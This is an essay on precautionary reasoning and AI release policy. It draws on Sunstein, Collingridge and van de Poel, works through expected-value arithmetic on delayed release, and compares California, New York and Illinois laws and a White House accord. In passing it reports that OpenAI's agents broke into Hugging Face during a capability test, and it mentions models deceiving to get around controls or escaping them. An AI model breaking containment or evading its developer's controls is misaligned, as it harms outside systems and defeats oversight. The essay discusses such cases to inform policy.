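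The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to such rules in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires governments to regulate a possible danger even if the evidence is weak and regulation is expensive. Sunstein argued that this principle forbids every course of action, because precautions create dangers too. A country that closes its nuclear plants for fear of an accident may burn more coal, and the smoke kills people. Strict drug trials protect patients from bad drugs, but some patients die waiting for good ones. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to offer guidance only because people consider some risks and overlook others. The water plants' old control software, for instance, may also have had dangerous faults.

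The best reply is to limit the rule to irreversible losses. If people wrongly hold back a useful system, they can usually release it later, but they can't take back a release that ends in extinction. Jonas had already reserved his rule for possible catastrophes, and Sunstein himself accepts a precautionary rule for harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible. But every death is irreversible, including those caused by delay. The rule therefore works best for losses that also prevent people from correcting the mistake, such as extinction or a regime that nobody can remove. It doesn't settle the case of the water software, where someone has to weigh the risks of release against the risks of delay.

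Someone also has to choose which forecasts of harm to take seriously. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, warns that people are drawn to thrilling but unlikely scenarios and neglect more important problems. His example is "grey goo", the engineer Eric Drexler's idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume the planet. Even Drexler came to think that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. Jonas's rule also applies only to forecasts that someone has made, so it would probably not have stopped CFCs.

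### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what is wrong with it. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

CFCs fit this description almost perfectly. Leaded petrol does not, because Henderson's warning came while it would still have been fairly easy to stop.

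A developer can easily change an AI model for as long as it runs the model on its own computers, but the systems that other people build around the model become harder to change over time. A water plant might be able to replace an AI agent's code in a weekend during the first year, but after ten years the plant's alarms, staff training and spare parts may all depend on the agent. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it can no longer easily change the model from the day of publication, because other people can run their own copies.

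Legislators face the same dilemma with their own rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A developer could follow this advice without forecasting, for example by having its agents write software in separate parts that engineers can replace one at a time.

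### What a delay is worth

Suppose a new model is worth 100 if it turns out to be harmless, which has a 90% chance, and −500 if it doesn't. Releasing it now is worth, on average,

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

If the developer waits a year, it loses 10 in benefits, so a harmless model is worth only 90. But suppose it finds out during that year which case holds. It can then release a harmless model and scrap a harmful one, and waiting is worth

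0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81

If it finds out nothing, it faces the same gamble a year later with less to gain:

0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31

Delaying release is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from the delay. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about building on wild land, made the general point in 1974 that when one option is irreversible and better information may arrive, keeping the other option open has some value.

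Real tests are imperfect, but they don't have to be very good to justify a delay. If a year of testing exposes a harmful model with probability d and never condemns a harmless one, waiting is worth

31 + 50d

which is more than 40 once d passes 18%. The tests could miss four in five harmful models and the delay would still be worthwhile. False alarms make a big difference, though. Tests that catch half the harmful models but also condemn a fifth of the harmless ones give

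0.8 × 81 − 0.5 × 50 = 39.8

which is slightly worse than releasing the model at once.

In these calculations, gains elsewhere can outweigh the loss of −500. If that figure stands for the end of humanity, Jonas would reject the gamble even though its average value is positive. The calculations also leave out the possibility that a rival releases a similar model in the meantime. That possibility is one reason labs want shared limits.

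In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Stich notes in *The Recombinant DNA Debate* that some relevant facts were not known, including how reliable the proposed containment facilities would be. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger. They also developed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as the evidence became more reassuring.

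The biologists could learn what they needed within a few years. An AI developer can likewise use a delay to find out whether its model helps people make weapons or breaks into computers. But no company would accept a delay long enough to find out what its agents' software will do in thirty years.

### Releasing a technology as an experiment

Van de Poel starts from this limit. He calls a technology experimental if people have used it too little to judge its benefits and dangers from experience. Releasing such a technology is an experiment on society whether or not anyone calls it that, so he asks what would make the experiment acceptable. The same technology can be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. He points out that engineers have run nuclear plants for more than fifty years, but that this gives them very little experience of storing waste for 10,000 years.

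An earlier textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had proposed informed consent, as in medical research. Van de Poel finds this unworkable for most technologies. Nobody can identify everyone a technology might affect, a single refusal could deprive everyone else of a large benefit, and the information that people would need may not exist. He goes back to the broader principles behind the codes of medical research (avoid harm, do good, respect people's choices and be fair) and derives 16 conditions from them. Four are especially relevant to a harm that nobody has foreseen:

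- increase the scale gradually, so that mistakes stay small and people learn from them;
- monitor the results;
- contain the risks as far as is reasonable;
- be able, and willing, to change or stop the experiment.

The earlier figures show why these conditions belong together. Suppose the developer releases its model to a tenth of its customers for a year. It collects a tenth of that year's benefits, so a harmless model is worth 91 in the end, and a harmful one does a tenth of the damage before the developer withdraws it. The average is

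0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 50 = 76.9

This is almost as good as a year of perfect testing. But if the harm takes longer than a year to appear, or the developer can't withdraw the model, a harmful model eventually does all its damage, and the average falls to

0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 500 = 31.9

AI developers have sometimes released models gradually. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four stages between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version, and looked for misuse as it went. It opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and by one estimate ChatGPT had 100 million users two months later. Developers still often give testers and selected customers early access, but once a new model is released in a popular app, it can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. That leaves developers little time to learn from the first million users.

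Developers monitor the models they host and can catch a user who asks for help with a crime. They see much less of what happens afterwards to what the models produce. The developer of the water software would know that its agent had finished the job, but not that other plants had copied the code. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't see even the initial use.

Containment has failed before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of what the models could do. Van de Poel's first condition is that people should use laboratory tests and other reasonable means of learning before they experiment on society. But laboratory work on AI agents, like that on recombinant DNA, can itself harm outsiders, so the other conditions have to apply to it too.

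A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but only if someone decides to. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in June 2026 and let the testing continue. New York is considering requiring emergency mechanisms that could isolate or shut down an advanced model acting out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Such mechanisms would not stop copies of a published model or code already running in water plants.

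Van de Poel's substitutes for consent are less well met. He wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment, and the people affected to have some influence on it and be able to withdraw. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to wait for approval. People can choose not to use a chatbot, but they can't avoid drinking the water, and the residents who will fall ill in thirty years may not have been born yet. The approving body would have to represent them even though, as Jonas complained, they can't vote for it.

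OpenAI has defended broad release on partly similar grounds. The Los Angeles Times quotes a statement in which Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI to cars, which society made safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws instead of stopping people from driving. The comparison supports learning by experience, but only for some harms. People could immediately see and count car crashes, yet the United States did not require seat belts in all new cars until 1968. The same cars also spread lead, which nobody could see, and governments took much longer to respond.

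Van de Poel regards his conditions as strong moral reasons that other reasons can sometimes outweigh, and he warns against treating them as a checklist. That seems right, since hardly any useful technology has met all 16. But a developer that can't meet one condition has more reason to meet the others. For example, if it intends to publish a model it can't recall, it should test the model much more thoroughly first.

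### Safety frameworks and California's law

The main duties developers now have before release began as promises. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. A framework typically lists dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and commits the developer to test for them and to add safeguards when a model acquires them. The developer therefore has a duty to find out what a model can do, and the precautions it must take depend on the results. But the developer can rewrite a voluntary framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

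California turned the practice into law with SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law, as recorded in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53* (2025), applies its strictest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and justify any significant change within 30 days. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new model and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. Normally every three months, they must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

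The law specifies the topics a company's framework must cover but not the standards or methods, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, and then requires the company to follow what it wrote. A company can therefore limit its obligations under the framework by promising little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any of these companies.

Singer and colleagues defend this design as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to manage the risks, makes them disclose their evidence, and uses it to write better laws later. This is a sensible way to begin when nobody knows which rules would work. But companies can publish the summaries "before, or concurrently with" the release, so outsiders may have no chance to read them first. If the developer hosts the model, it can still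 respond to objections after release, but if it publishes the model itself, outsiders would learn of the danger too late for anyone to prevent it.

The law also covers only some kinds of harm. A "catastrophic risk" must be a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Leaded petrol would not have met a definition like this, because it harmed millions of people a little at a time. CFCs would not have met it either, because nobody foresaw the damage before 1974. The faulty water software might make more than 50 people ill at once, but it would not qualify because the definition does not include writing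 bad code among the things the model must have done.

Even the break-in at Hugging Face may have fallen outside the duty to report incidents. It apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. In that case, the law would have required a report only if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

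### New York, Illinois and the White House

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than the current version. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarises the original as prohibiting releases that posed a risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced its requirements with duties close to California's. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

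New York's RAISE Act differs from California's SB 53 in a few useful ways, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, and the state's financial regulator can write further rules. From 2028, the regulator will also report every year on incidents and recommend changes to any part of the law. California's yearly recommendations concern only which models and developers the law covers, so no one is required to check whether its definition of catastrophe leaves anything out. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate AI systems independently and help to review companies' frameworks.

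Neither state requires independent audits, but Illinois will require them every year from 2028 under SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. That may slightly overstate the change. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements, and a company could comply perfectly with a framework that never considers slow or distant harm. Audits would still catch a company that skipped its own tests.

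The White House accord of September 29, 2026 goes beyond disclosure but is not legally binding. Its six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who checks them again, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems are fixed. The layers address the failure at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when warnings did not reach the people who could have acted on them.

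The accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls a month later. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The federal government also has a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the terms of that process (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials can learn something from a confidential review, but outsiders can't tell what the officials looked for.

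| Duty | What someone has to find out | What the developer has to disclose | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary frameworks | Whatever the developer promises to test | Whatever it chooses | Until the developer rewrites it |
| California's SB 53 | What the developer's own framework requires | Framework, risk summaries and serious incidents | Yearly reviews |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, and the state has to consider what the law has missed | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Yearly reviews |
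| Illinois's SB 315 | Whether the developer meets the framework requirements | Much the same, with audit reports | Yearly audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Whether the developer's controls work | A timetable for its controls | Dates only up to January 2027 |

### Duties that last longer

The yearly reviews could continue for decades, but only while the developer remains in business and is large enough for the laws to cover. They also cover only its current models, not the work older ones have left behind. When a developer removes sensitive details from a published document, California and New York require it to keep the full version for five years. Investigators in the poisoned town would be looking for that version 25 years after the requirement to keep it had ended.

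Developers of some other technologies are expected to monitor the effects for longer. Under a 2001 European directive, a company that wants to sell a genetically modified crop needs a plan for monitoring it after release, including for effects that nobody anticipated. Permission lasts for ten years at most, and then the company has to apply again. American regulators recommend that developers of some gene therapies follow their patients for 15 years.

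A similar duty for AI agents could apply to the work most likely to last, such as software in water plants and power stations. The developer and deployer would record where the software went, pay for regular inspections, and leave the records and the money with an independent body in case either company closed. Suppose that an engineer inspects the oldest code every five years and has a 30% chance of finding the fault each time. If the inspections are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of the five inspections by year 25 finds it is

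1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Someone would have to keep looking for faults after release and have the authority to order repairs, but nobody would have to foresee the faults before release. This duty would be harder to impose on a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it doesn't know who is using the model or what they have built with it.
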